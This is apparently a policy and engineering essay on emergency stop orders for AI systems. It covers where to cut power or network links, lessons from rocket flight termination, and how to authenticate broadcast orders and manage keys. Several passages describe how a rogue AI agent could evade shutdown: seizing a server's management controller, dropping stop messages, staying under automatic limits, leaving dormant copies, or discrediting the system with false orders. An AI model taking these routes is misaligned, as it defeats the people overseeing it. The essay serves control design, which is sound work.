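A management controller is a small computer on the server's circuit board, with its own processor and usually its own network port. Technicians use it to restart machines whose operating system has crashed, and it can likewise cut power to the main processor whatever the AI software is doing. It is probably the cheapest option for a data centre, since nearly every server already has one, but security researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in these controllers. An agent that took one over could discard the shutdown order, or obey it and later switch the server back on.

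The security processor on an AI chip checks the chip's firmware, its built-in software, when the chip starts. It is harder to attack. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Nvidia's documents place the secret key on the chip itself, where only highly specialised tools could remove it. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted there thought that a firmware update could add location checks to existing chips. A stop function might be possible in the same way, though this is a guess. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, are more cautious about mechanisms of this kind, which in their view need robust protection against tampering, potentially by states, and a long lead time. The chip also has no antenna. An order has to reach it through the server, and a compromised server could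 simply drop the message. (Offline licences avoid this problem, because they need no stop order.)

A network switch can stop an AI system in two ways. If it cuts the links to the outside, the model keeps running but can't serve users or act on other machines. If it cuts the links between servers, a model spread over several of them stalls, because the chips must constantly exchange data to produce output. A relay that cuts power to the switch is safer than a command to its software, which an agent with the right password could reverse.

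Backup batteries and generators would keep the servers running if the receiver opened only the breaker at the grid connection, so it has to open the breakers between those backups and the servers. Many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, which means the receiver usually has to open two sets of breakers. Many data centres already have an emergency power-off button that disconnects a whole room, including the batteries, and a relay wired alongside the button would do the same. Cutting power has severe side effects. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. Opening breakers in one building is far less dangerous, but a hospital with records on servers in the same room would still lose access to those records.

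Vehicles are different because stopping them can do harm. A car that loses power on a motorway needs its steering and brakes for several more seconds, and it shouldn't come to rest in a tunnel. The driving software is best at finding a safe place to stop, but it is also what the order is meant to overrule. A compromise would be to give that software perhaps thirty seconds before a separate controller cuts the motor and applies the brakes. If thousands of cars stopped this way at the same time, they could block the roads that ambulances need.

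Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate data centre controls, including kill switches for chips, as high in technological readiness, meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. They rate mechanisms built into hardware and controls in software as low, and add that software may be easier to subvert. The ratings apply to broad groups of measures, so they don't show that any particular switch would work, but they do favour connecting the receiver to data centre controls rather than to mechanisms built into hardware.

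The more precisely a cut-off device singles out the AI system, the closer it tends to be to software that the system could reach. The best arrangement for a data centre is probably one relay that cuts power to the network switches serving the AI servers, and another that cuts power to the servers themselves if a second order arrives. The operator would have to keep the AI servers on their own circuits, which is easy in a new building but expensive in an old one.

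### Getting the signal through the wall

Network engineers are familiar with the need for a roof antenna because accurate clocks depend on GPS signals, and AI Frontiers reports that these often can't penetrate data centre walls. On the mailing list of NANOG, an association of North American network operators, one engineer advised ordering a spot on the roof and having the building's staff place the antenna there. Another operator there had built cheap indoor clocks because roof cabling was not an option at every site, and found that most places with good power and network connections had poor satellite reception.

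Tenants of a leased building do not own its roof. Equinix's *I need to install a GPS antenna for timing services* (2022), a help page from a large data centre company, tells customers to reserve roof space. The antenna platform costs extra, and the customer installs the cable to the data hall. A law that required tenants to have receivers would also have to give them a right to use the roof, or make the building's operator responsible for the receivers.

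Cable length matters more at higher frequencies. *Revolutionising GNSS connectivity for hyperscale data centers*, a case study from HUBER+SUHNER, which sells an alternative to coaxial cable, gives coaxial loss as roughly 0.2 to 0.3 decibels per metre at satellite-navigation frequencies. Over 100 metres that is 20 to 30 decibels, which leaves between 1 percent and 0.1 percent of the signal's power. The loss is roughly proportional to the square root of the frequency, so the same cable would lose only about 2 decibels at 10 MHz and deliver more than half of a shortwave signal's power. Longwave would lose even less.

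Meta (2022) has described a more elaborate system for bringing satellite time into its data centres:

1. An antenna with a clear view of the sky receives the satellite signals.
2. In a version that Meta tested in Dublin, a laser sends the signal down an optical fibre, which can carry it for several kilometres without an amplifier and can use fibre already in the building.
3. A receiver card, which works with an atomic clock, extracts the time.
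4. A time server distributes it over the data centre's network, to as many as a million clients.

Some of this equipment could be reused for a stop order. The roof position, cable route and spare fibres are useful for any radio band. The antenna and receiver card work only at satellite-navigation frequencies, so a longwave or shortwave order would need its own antenna and receiver. The last stage is unsuitable because each client has to request the time from the server, and the answer arrives over the ordinary network, where a compromised switch could block it. A stop order should leave the chain before that stage and travel to the relay on its own wire.

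A navigation satellite could also carry the stop order itself. Japan's QZSS satellites already broadcast disaster warnings at 250 bits per second on one of the frequencies that GPS uses, so a 1,000-bit order would take a few seconds. Existing antennas could pick it up, though the receivers would need new software and a separate output. Staff would soon notice a broken antenna cable, because Meta's software continuously monitors the antenna and the number of satellites in view, whereas the cable to a dedicated stop-order antenna could stay broken for years because it is used only in an emergency. However, navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and a cheap jammer nearby can block them.

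### Flight termination on rockets and drones

For decades, launch ranges have built radio receivers that must stop a machine whose computer may have failed. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its two solid rocket boosters flew on. About 37 seconds later, a safety officer on the ground destroyed both by radio. The command worked because each booster had its own destruct equipment. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* lists two antennas, two receiver-decoders and a range-safety battery among the parts on each booster.

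The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), usually called RCC 319, sets the current American requirements. American military test ranges wrote it with NASA and other agencies. A flight termination system must have an independent main power source and be able to work independently of every other system on the vehicle, and no failure elsewhere may disable it. The receiver's output should go directly to the devices that arm the explosives, without passing through the flight computer. No single fault may disable the system, so most parts come in pairs, each with its own battery.

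The receiver must accept an "arm" command before it will act on a "terminate" command. In the older version, each command is a pair of audio tones. Tones A and C arm the system, and then A and B end the flight. Newer receivers use digital messages and may miss at most one in 10,000. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the action. In 95 percent of the directions around the vehicle, the signal must be at least 12 decibels (about sixteen times) stronger than the receiver needs.

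A stop-order receiver could copy nearly all of this. The two-stage command would suit the two relays described above. The standard's battery rule, which adds a 50 percent margin to most of the expected consumption, also carries over. A receiver that draws 2 watts would use 144 watt-hours in a three-day blackout, so with the margin it would need a battery of 216 watt-hours, about a third of what a car battery holds.

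Technicians test a rocket's receiver within 180 days of launch. Within three days of launch, they test the whole chain on its flight batteries, with simulators in place of the detonators. Within an hour, they send a live radio command, usually the arming one, from the real transmitter. If anybody then switches a receiver off, they have to repeat the radio test. A data centre has no launch day, so its operator would have to test on a schedule. The test could be more realistic than a rocket's, though, because the operator can cut the power to a rack and restore it afterwards.

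The required reliability is 0.999 at 95 percent confidence, a figure that an older launch rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also used. To demonstrate it by trial alone, engineers would need about 2,995 successes in a row, because a system with a reliability of exactly 0.999 would have just under a 5 percent chance of achieving that. Nobody destroys that many rockets in testing, so the council treats the requirement as met if the designers follow its rules and every part passes its tests.

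That figure is excellent for one rocket but less so for a large fleet. With 1,000 independent receivers at 0.999 each, the chance that all of them work is only 37 percent. With 10,000, about ten would fail on average. Ten failures wouldn't matter much if the purpose were to reduce load on a power grid, but an AI agent that can copy itself may need only one surviving server to keep running. A site with a powerful system should therefore have two complete receivers, each able to cut off the system on its own. If their failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be one in a million, but a shared roof or design fault would make it higher.

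The comparison also fails because a rocket sends information back. The command to it goes one way, but the vehicle separately transmits the signal strength at each receiver, the battery voltages and whether a command has produced an output. The safety officer can usually also track where the vehicle is. In a blackout, the sender of a stop order to an AI system would have none of this information.

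Drones resemble AI systems more closely because they have a computer that makes decisions. RCC 319 requires a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot to have a termination path independent of its ordinary control link. The ordinary link can serve as the backup, but it must not be able to override the independent path. The equivalent at a data centre would be that no command from the operator's network could cancel a stop order that arrived by radio. Termination must also bring a drone down inside a cleared area, a condition that a self-driving car on a public road cannot meet.

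### Letting the machine stop itself

Rocketry has been moving away from ending flights by radio command. Since 2017, SpaceX's Falcon 9 has flown with an autonomous flight termination system, in which an onboard unit compares the rocket's position and speed with limits set before launch and ends the flight if the rocket crosses them. This removes the delay of a human decision and the need for a radio link. The Range Commanders Council still requires specific approval before such a unit replaces the command receiver. It also requires at least two independent sources of tracking data, and two organisations must validate the limits separately.

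An AI data centre could have a similar unit that cuts the network when, say, outgoing traffic exceeds a limit. Gruetzemacher recommends such automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as when many AI agents interact faster than people can supervise them. For an AI system that deliberately resists control, he would have people authorise escalating measures, because such a system adapts.

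Choosing what an automatic unit should measure is difficult. Two satellite receivers can establish that a rocket has left its corridor, but there is no comparable measurement for an AI system that has begun to pursue the wrong goal, and a system that knew the traffic limit could stay just below it. An automatic unit could supplement a broadcast order by catching crude and sudden failures, but it doesn't seem able to replace a person who has other evidence.

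### Machines that the order would never reach

This control path works only if the site has a receiver. Barnett and colleagues think it would be relatively straightforward to shut down AI systems that exist only in data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. Few home users would have a reason to install a receiver.

Shortwave and satellite broadcasts easily reach other countries, but a legal requirement to fit AI hardware with receivers is hard to extend abroad. Even if hardware is exported with a receiver, someone might remove it in transit. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 export-controlled AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million. Buyers of smuggled chips would be very unlikely to install the antenna a receiver needs.

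People who have downloaded an open-weight model can move the file to a machine without a receiver. The only fully effective control would have been to withhold the weights, and no later order can undo their publication.

Cutting the power stops a model from running but leaves its weights on the disk, ready to load again. Gruetzemacher notes that a contained system may have left dormant copies on other devices, and that lifting the containment before someone has removed them would recreate the original problem. The cut-off device should therefore stay off until a person resets it on site, even if the broadcast ends. Someone must also find the other copies. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing internet addresses, among other methods, but concede that the search could be effectively impossible.

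### How fast coverage would grow

Suppose that a law required receivers in new hardware only. The share of the installed base with a working receiver would depend on how long hardware lasts and how fast sales grow. If sales are flat, the share after *t* years is *c* × *t*/*L*, where *L* is the hardware's life in years and *c* is the fraction of new units whose receivers work. If sales multiply by *g* every year, it is

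*c* × (1 − *g*^−*t*) / (1 − *g*^−*L*).

Both formulas apply until *t* reaches *L*, after which the share stays at *c*. The table assumes that every unit lasts exactly *L* years and that *c* is 90 percent, which is probably generous.

| Hardware | Assumed life | Assumed growth in sales | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by computing power | 5 years | × 2.5 a year | 55% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
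| AI servers, by number | 5 years | × 1.3 a year | 28% | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Home computers | 6 years | None | 15% | 45% | 75% | 90% |
| Cars | 15 years | None | 6% | 18% | 30% | 60% |

The growth rate in the first row matches a forecast, cited by Barnett and colleagues in 2025, that AI computing power would increase a hundredfold by 2030. The other growth rates and all the lifetimes are guesses. Coverage of self-driving cars would rise faster than the last row shows, because manufacturers have yet to build most of them. The table measures time from when equipped hardware goes on sale, which could be years after the law passes.

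The first row looks better than it is because total computing power is also growing. At 2.5 times a year, it would be 15.6 times as large after three years. The 15 percent without working receivers would then equal 2.3 times all the AI computing power that existed when the rule began. An agent looking for somewhere to run would have more unprotected capacity than before.

Data centres could be covered more quickly, because a receiver that operates a building's breakers or network switches can cut off every server behind them, old or new. A rule that applied to sites could therefore cover most large data centres as soon as electricians had installed the receivers. Home computers and cars have no such shared switch, so a mandate could probably cover them only slowly, as old hardware is replaced.

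## Writing an order that receivers can trust

If a receiver can open a building's breakers by itself, anyone who gets it to accept a message can shut the building down. An attacker could spoof an order by transmitting a false message that receivers take for a genuine one, or replay an order by recording a genuine message and sending it again later, which requires no key. The message format has to defeat both attacks and still be short and simple enough for receivers to pick up a real order in bad conditions.

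### The fields in a stop order

Six fields would be enough. The sizes below are suggestions, and the first five fields add up to 15 bytes.

| Field | Size | Purpose | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 4 bytes | Selects the receivers that should obey | Every receiver in range obeys, including those in hospitals |
| Action | 1 byte | Selects an entry from a list stored in the receiver | A complete stop is the only possible order |
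| Time | 4 bytes | Gives the moment of issue | Receivers can't tell a fresh order from one that an attacker held back |
| Expiry | 2 bytes | Gives the number of minutes for which the order is valid | An old order stays valid for ever |
| Sequence number | 4 bytes | Distinguishes each order from earlier ones | An attacker can replay an order until it expires |
| Proof of origin | 32 to 2,420 bytes | Shows that the sender had the right key or code | Anyone with a transmitter can issue orders |

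The proof has to cover all the other fields. Otherwise an attacker could take the proof from an order to throttle one site and attach it to an order to stop every site.

An encrypted order still needs a timestamp and an expiry time. Germany is introducing a two-way system in which grid operators send encrypted commands to solar panels, heat pumps and batteries. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker on the network path who can't read or change a command can still hold it back and release it later, after as much as 48 hours in some configurations, and the equipment will carry it out. Tests on laboratory hardware confirmed the weakness. An attacker can achieve the same effect on a radio broadcast by jamming the original and later replaying a recording of it.

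The expiry makes it harder to keep prepared orders in a safe at each transmitter. Nobody can fill in the time of issue in advance, so each sealed order would have to be valid for a fixed period, such as a month, and somebody would have to replace the whole set every month.

The sequence number protects the site from replays until the order expires. If staff restart a data centre three hours after a stop order that is valid for a day, a replay of that order could stop it again. To prevent this, the receiver must store the number of the last order it accepted in memory that survives a power cut, and reject any order whose number isn't higher. Numbering also lets the receiver treat copies that arrive by longwave and by satellite as a single order.

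### Missed orders and false orders

Stricter checks make a receiver less likely to obey a false order, but may make it more likely to ignore a genuine one. If ignoring a genuine order does harm *M* and obeying a false one does harm *F*, the receiver should obey whenever the probability that the order is genuine exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If ignoring a genuine order would do nine times as much harm as obeying a false one, the threshold is only 10 percent, which seems to favour lenient receivers.

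Real emergencies are rare. If the government issues one genuine order every 20 years and attackers get one false order a year past the checks, 20 of every 21 orders that receivers obey will be false. Site operators would probably disconnect their receivers long before the genuine order came. A hostile state could use false orders to halt another country's data centres, and a rogue AI agent could use them to discredit the system before anyone needed it.

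A good proof of origin leaves almost no doubt about an order that arrives intact, so the difficult cases arise when the receiver can't complete its checks. If the proof arrives damaged, the receiver should wait for a repeat. If the proof and sequence number are good but the receiver's own clock has failed, a data centre should probably obey, because the worst likely result is a genuine order taking effect late. A self-driving car probably shouldn't obey, because of the danger of an unnecessary stop.

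### Switching lamps and power plants by longwave

The 200-bit-per-second longwave system mentioned earlier is the existing system most similar to a broadcast stop order. It belongs to EFR, a Munich company owned by three German energy companies, and has been running since 1993. Its transmitters are near Frankfurt, Magdeburg and Budapest, and each has a range of about 500 km, according to EFR.

Around 300 client companies, mostly energy suppliers, enter commands through a web application or a program on their own computers, according to *BlinkenCity* (2025) by the security research firm Positive Security. EFR's computers pass each command to a transmitter, which repeats it automatically. Receivers in Germany, Austria, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia then switch relays on street lamps, heat pumps, car chargers, industrial freezers, and solar, wind and biogas plants. Positive Security found a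 figure of over 1.6 million receivers in company documents, but EFR's website now gives 1.35 million. Owners may have replaced some receivers since then, though neither source explains the difference.

Each message contains a 16-bit number identifying the client company, followed by the address of a single receiver or a group. Groups nest inside one another. Energy companies typically use the upper levels for the type and size of plant and the lower levels for the region. A short message can therefore turn down all of a company's large wind farms, and a slightly longer one can turn down only those in one district. Several relays on the same receiver can represent different levels of output, which lets a grid operator reduce a solar plant's power without disconnecting it.

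A stop order could copy this scheme almost unchanged, with levels for the operator, the type of AI system, the region and the individual site. The relays could also convey several degrees of throttling through three or four pairs of contacts, without a data cable.

### What Bräunlein and Melette found

Fabian Bräunlein and Luca Melette of Positive Security came across one of these receivers in a Berlin street lamp that had lost its cover. They presented their research on 28 December 2024 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. *BlinkenCity* (Bräunlein and Melette, 2024) reported that the switching commands had no encryption or proof of origin, and that receivers obeyed forged ones. The time signal, sent every ten seconds, also had no protection against alteration or replay, and a false time could set off functions programmed into a receiver. In close-range demonstrations,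 the two researchers disconnected a solar installation delivering about 2.5 kilowatts and made a street lamp blink in Morse code.

The order-entry system was also exposed, because clients could reach it over the internet. One portal leaked past commands and the list of client numbers to visitors who hadn't logged in, until EFR fixed the fault. Proof of origin added at the transmitter wouldn't stop an intruder in such a portal, because the transmitter would certify the intruder's commands too. This is another reason to attach a stop order's proof of origin on an offline computer.

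Bräunlein and Melette estimated that the system controlled 60 GW in Germany. Generating capacity made up 40 GW, half solar and half wind. The other 20 GW was load, with 10 GW from night storage heaters, 8 GW from heat pumps and 2 GW from car chargers. The wind figure is particularly uncertain because it comes from five companies that EFR had named as examples and that may no longer use the system. The generation figures are maximum outputs, which solar and wind installations never all reach at once.

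Much less than 60 GW would still be dangerous. The researchers calculated that a sudden imbalance of 18 GW would shift the frequency of a fully loaded European grid by 1 hertz. A drop from 50 to 49 hertz is enough to start automatic disconnection of customers. For comparison, the unexpected loss of about 3.3 GW in Poland in 2021 lowered the frequency by 0.16 hertz. Albert Moser, a professor of power systems at RWTH Aachen University, told the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* that an attack on this scale could cause the first Europe-wide blackout. He was judging the effect of such an attack, not whether anyone could carry it out.

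EFR publicly denied that a network of rogue transmitters could overpower its own. In a letter earlier in December, its lawyers had said only that an attacker would need many transmitters more than 200 metres high. Bräunlein and Melette also considered this requirement the biggest obstacle, and thought it more plausible that a state would take over the real transmitters.

### The encrypted version that nobody bought

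EFR had known about part of the problem for over a decade. Researchers at the University of Siegen reported in 2013 that the time signal was unprotected, and by 2015 the company had developed an encrypted protocol. No customers were willing to pay for it, which isn't surprising, because each would have borne its own share of the cost while most of the benefit, a more secure grid, went to everybody. Data centre operators would have the same incentive to save money on stop-order receivers. A government that wants proof of origin should therefore require it before any receivers are installed.

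EFR also told the researchers that very large power plants weren't supposed to use its receivers. German law requires a more advanced two-way link for plants above 100 kilowatts, but Bräunlein and Melette had found a solar park where four receivers controlled 80 megawatts. EFR then warned its customers against this use. Hackaday's *38C3* (2025) reported the researchers' view that correcting this oversight could deal with most of the threat for the least effort.

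The planned replacement is the two-way system that Stoll and colleagues studied. It uses smart meter gateways, which connect a building's meters and electrical equipment to the grid operator. As of 2024, the schedule left the largest plants until last, from 2028, and Bräunlein and Melette wanted to reverse that order. Installation has been slow. According to *Neue Umsetzungshilfe für 14a-Anlagen und kleinere Erzeugungsanlagen zum 1. Januar 2026* (2025), guidance from the German grid operator EWE NETZ, the law has required control boxes since 25 February 2025, but the industry wasn't ready to install them in large numbers. EWE NETZ planned to start an introductory phase during 2026. Bayernwerk's *Steuern ohne Box* describes successful tests of control directly from the gateway, without a separate box, which the company expected to be in widespread use from mid-2026. In July 2026, an industry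 position paper in the German parliament's Lobbyregister proposed replacing outdated control technology between 2026 and 2028 and giving priority to larger existing plants, much as Bräunlein and Melette had suggested.

EFR's clients can solve the problem of insecure broadcasts by no longer relying on them. A stop order for use in a blackout can't depend on the gateways instead, because they need communication networks that might be down. Receivers therefore need a way to authenticate the broadcast itself.

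### Three ways to authenticate a broadcast

In the simplest scheme, the sender and every receiver share one secret key. Perrig, Song and colleagues (2005) explain in *Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* that this fails in a broadcast because any receiver that can check messages with the key can also forge them. An opponent would have to take apart only one receiver to get the key. Digital signatures, delayed key disclosure and hashed stop codes avoid this because the receiver never holds a secret that could produce a new order.

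#### Digital signatures

The sender signs the order with a private key, and receivers check it with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 64-byte signatures and 32-byte public keys. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out an Ed25519 private key from the public one. This risk matters because a receiver might stay in service for 20 years. ML-DSA-44, a newer standard meant to resist quantum computers, has 2,420-byte signatures.

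Perrig and colleagues objected in 2005 that signing every packet of a continuous stream would take too much computing power and too many bits. A receiver that may get one real stop order in a decade can easily take a second to check it, so for stop orders only signature size is still a problem, mainly with ML-DSA.

#### Delayed key disclosure

TESLA can use much shorter proofs because it releases each key only after it is too late to forge a message with it. It relies on a one-way function *F*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

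1. The sender picks a random key *K_N* and applies *F* repeatedly, so that *K_(N−1)* = *F*(*K_N*), and so on down to *K_0*.
2. Every receiver gets *K_0* in advance, in a form that it can trust, such as a signed message.
3. The sender uses the keys in the opposite order, one for each interval of time. In interval *i*, it computes a short tag from the message and *K_i*, and broadcasts the message with the tag.
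4. The receiver checks its clock to make sure that the sender can't have released *K_i* yet, and stores the message.
5. Some intervals later, the sender broadcasts *K_i*. The receiver applies *F* to it *i* times. If the result is *K_0*, the key is genuine, and the receiver can use it to check the tag.

Anyone can forge a tag once the sender releases the key, but by then receivers reject new messages for that interval. A receiver that misses one key can compute it from any later one. A receiver must drop even a genuine message if it arrives after its key is released, because the receiver cannot tell it from a forgery.

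Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, uses TESLA to authenticate its navigation data without replies from receivers. The service began on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. The Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph, or driving recorder, with this function since December 2025. According to the same page, the service doesn't prevent spoofing or jamming, but it lets receivers identify data that they can't authenticate.

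Galileo has little capacity for authentication data. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) describes a 40-bit authentication field in each two-second page of data, which gives the service 20 bits per second. At that rate, an Ed25519 signature would take 25.6 seconds to send and an ML-DSA-44 signature 16 minutes. European GNSS Service Centre's *Updated documentation and cryptographic material* instead requires receivers to verify at least 40 tag bits for each set of navigation data. A 40-bit tag is short but adequate, because an attacker sending guesses at 200 bits per second would need about 7,000 years to try every possible tag, and the correct tag changes with each key.

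The difficulty is keeping the receiver's clock accurate. Galileo usually releases a key after 30 seconds, as Fernandez Hernandez (2025) explains in *Galileo OSNMA*, and receivers need an outside time source accurate to between 30 and 300 seconds to be sure that the entire signal isn't a replay. *Crystal Oscillators in OSNMA-Enabled Receivers* (2025) reports that ordinary receiver clocks accumulate errors unless they are corrected. A typical clock crystal might be off by 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day, which would exceed the 30-second limit after about 17 days and the 300-second limit in less than six months. Correcting the clock by radio gives attackers a way to manipulate it, and *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) found that doing so can defeat the protection.

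#### Secret stop codes

The third method needs neither a clock nor a signature. The sender generates a random 32-byte code, keeps it secret and stores only its hash in each receiver. The hash comes from a one-way function, so someone who extracts it from a stolen receiver can't recover the code. In an emergency the sender broadcasts the code, and each receiver hashes it and checks the result against the stored hash. Even a quantum computer would need around 2^128 steps to find the code by searching, which is far too many to be practical.

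However, the hash can't authenticate the address or expiry sent with the code, so an attacker who hears the code can rebroadcast it with a different address. Each combination of action and region therefore needs its own code. A receiver with five possible actions, each at regional and national level, would store only ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

The code also stops being secret the first time anyone uses it. Receivers that obeyed can delete the hash and move on to the next one, but a receiver that was switched off at the time would still obey a replay months later. Issuing a different code for each month would limit how long a replay could work, but each receiver would need a clock accurate to within a day or so.

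### Comparing the proofs on air

The table gives transmission times for longwave at 200 bits per second. EFR's format adds three bits to each byte to mark its beginning and end and to detect errors, so each byte takes 11 bits to send. The TESLA row assumes a 5-byte tag and a 16-byte key.

| Method | Bits | Time at 200 bits/s | Time in EFR's format | Need for a clock | Protection against replay | Quantum computers |
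|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 signature (64 bytes) | 512 | 2.56 s | 3.52 s | Only to check the expiry | Good, if the signature covers time and sequence number | Vulnerable |
| ML-DSA-44 signature (2,420 bytes) | 19,360 | 96.8 s | 133.1 s | Only to check the expiry | Good, if the signature covers time and sequence number | Designed to resist them |
| TESLA tag and key (21 bytes) | 168 | 0.84 s, plus the wait for the key | 1.16 s, plus the wait for the key | Essential | Good while the clock is right | Resistant, if the proof of the first key is too |
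| Stop code (32 bytes) | 256 | 1.28 s | 1.76 s | None | Poor after the first use | Resistant |

Longer proofs also cause more missed orders. If one bit in 1,000 arrives wrong and the receiver can't correct errors, a stop code arrives intact 77 percent of the time, an Ed25519 signature 60 percent of the time, and an ML-DSA-44 signature about four times in a billion. Error correction can fix this, but it adds more bits. An ML-DSA-44 signature would also need at least ten messages in EFR's format, because the format has only one byte for the message length.

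For longwave, an Ed25519 signature seems the best choice for orders that specify an address and an action. The full order would be 79 bytes and take 3.2 seconds to send, or 4.3 seconds in EFR's format. A stop code could serve as a fallback for a complete stop, although a receiver that accepts either a code or a signature is only as secure as the weaker of the two. TESLA would shorten the transmission by less than two seconds but add a wait of perhaps 30 seconds. It makes more sense for frequent messages, such as a regular time signal. On digital television, a quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 signature takes only about a millisecond to send.

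### Who holds the keys

Hundreds of companies have access to EFR's transmitters, and the receivers cannot distinguish a company's real command from one forged by another company. If commands were signed, each operator could have a key that works only on its own machines, and a government could have one that works on all of them. Under the House bill, the government's key would presumably belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A company with servers abroad could use its own key without asking either country's government, if it could find a transmitter.

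Giving a single official the only key is risky, because the official may be unreachable in a blackout and a thief needs to steal only one key. It is safer to give keys to several people and require a minimum number of them to approve an order. Suppose each holder has an 80 percent chance of being reachable, a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing each key, and all these events are independent.

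| Approvals required | Chance that a genuine order can go out | Chance that thieves can forge one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.00003% |

Requiring any three of five key holders to approve an order makes both forgery and the blocking of genuine orders less likely than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five would make forgery almost impossible but would block two out of three genuine orders. These estimates optimistically assume that the holders fail independently, but one storm could cut off several holders and one corrupt supplier could compromise several keys.

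The simplest way to enforce the rule is to store five public keys in each receiver and broadcast three signatures, which takes 7.7 seconds. The holders don't have to meet, because each could sign a copy of the same order and take it to a different transmitter. The receiver would act once it had collected three valid signatures. In a threshold signature scheme, the holders jointly produce one signature of normal length, but they have to exchange data first, which may be difficult in a blackout.

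For a stop code, the holders can use secret sharing. The sender chooses a random curve of the form *y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *s* is the code, and gives each of the five holders a different point on it. Any three points determine the curve and reveal *s*, but two points are compatible with every possible code. Real systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. However, whoever combines the points then knows the entire code and can use it alone.

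The European GNSS Service Centre publishes Galileo's public key and the certificates closest to it on its website, while the EU's space agency publishes the root certificates they depend on, according to the centre's *Galileo OSNMA Internet Data Distribution*. A manufacturer that checks the full chain of certificates would therefore notice if an intruder had changed only the centre's website. Stop-order receivers need the same care at the factory, because a false public key installed there would make every later check worthless.

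### Replacing a stolen key

If a company finds that someone has stolen a key to its web servers, it can install a new one and see which machines have accepted it. The sender of a one-way broadcast can only announce the replacement, without learning which receivers got it.

A stolen key must not be able to authorise its own replacement, or the thief could install a new key first and lock out the rightful sender. Each receiver needs a second public key, whose private key is kept offline in a safe and used only to sign replacements. With Ed25519, a replacement message containing the new key and a signature is 111 bytes long and takes 4.4 seconds to send. With ML-DSA-44, whose public keys are 1,312 bytes long, it takes two and a half minutes. Installing the new key should also restart the sequence numbers. Otherwise, if the thief had already sent an order with the highest possible number, receivers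 would reject every genuine order after it, even those signed with the new key.

Galileo's receivers store the root of a Merkle tree, which commits the sender to a set of future keys. The sender hashes each public key, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only the root remains. A tree of 16 keys has four levels, so the sender introduces a new key by broadcasting it with four neighbouring hashes, and the receiver recomputes the root. For a stop order with 32-byte keys and hashes, this takes 160 bytes and 6.4 seconds to send. If receivers never go back to an earlier key in the tree, accepting the new key also retires the stolen one.

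The tree would also give Ed25519 some protection against quantum computers. An attacker needs the public key to compute the private one, but receivers hold only a hash until the sender broadcasts the key with an order. The attacker would then have to break the key before the order expired, or find a receiver that had missed the order and still trusted that key.

Galileo's satellites continually broadcast the state of the keys. The documentation of a software decoder on Docs.rs lists separate status values for a revoked key chain, a new public key, a revoked public key, a new tree and an alert. The operators rehearsed a public key revocation in December 2023, before the service became operational. Galileo's receivers can also get new keys over the internet, but stop-order receivers shouldn't count on being able to do that.

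A stop-order station could copy the continual status messages by putting the current key number and its proof into every test broadcast. A receiver that was off when the replacement key was first announced would then get the update from a later test. A receiver with a broken antenna would keep missing it, and a thief transmitting close by could still use the old key. Giving each key an expiry date, such as a year after installation, would end this risk without any message. But a receiver that missed every renewal during that year would then reject genuine orders, and the sender wouldn't know. For large data centres, it would be safer for an inspector to visit after a theft and check which key the receiver holds.

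## Deciding what a receiver should do when it hears nothing

A receiver that hears nothing for a day can't distinguish between a sender with no order to give, a jammer blocking the order, and a broken antenna cable, so its designer has to decide in advance what it should do. One option is to let the AI system run until a stop order arrives, so that silence changes nothing. The other is to use a dead-man timer, which stops the system unless a new permission arrives before a deadline. The name comes from trains that brake automatically if the driver lets go of a handle or pedal.

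A working timer cuts off its AI system when the last permission it received expires. To shut systems down, the sender stops transmitting permissions and waits. This works even if a receiver's antenna has failed, so nobody has to confirm that a stop order arrived. Petrie (2025) proposes timers in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* because some AI chips may be in unknown places, shielded from radio and without an internet connection, and Petrie sees no reliable way to send them an "off" signal. The sender still has to trust that nobody has bypassed the timers.

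Most faults and attacks have the opposite effect under the two designs.

| Event | System runs until a stop order arrives | System runs only with fresh permission |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | It keeps running and misses any order | It stops when its permission expires |
| Broken antenna | It keeps running, perhaps for years before anyone notices | It stops, and the operator finds the fault |
| Transmitter fault | All systems keep running | All systems stop at about the same time |
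| Theft of the signing key | The thief can stop systems | The thief can keep systems running |
| Replay of an old message | It may stop a system again | It may keep a system running |

A hostile state trying to shut down another country's data centres would have to forge a signature under the first design, but only transmit noise for long enough under the second. V32 was off the air for two or three days after the jamming of its first frequency began, so any data centre that relied on that frequency for daily permissions would have shut down. A rogue AI agent would have reason not to block permissions, because losing them would shut it down, as with the All-OK signal in Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's proposal.

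### How an offline licence works

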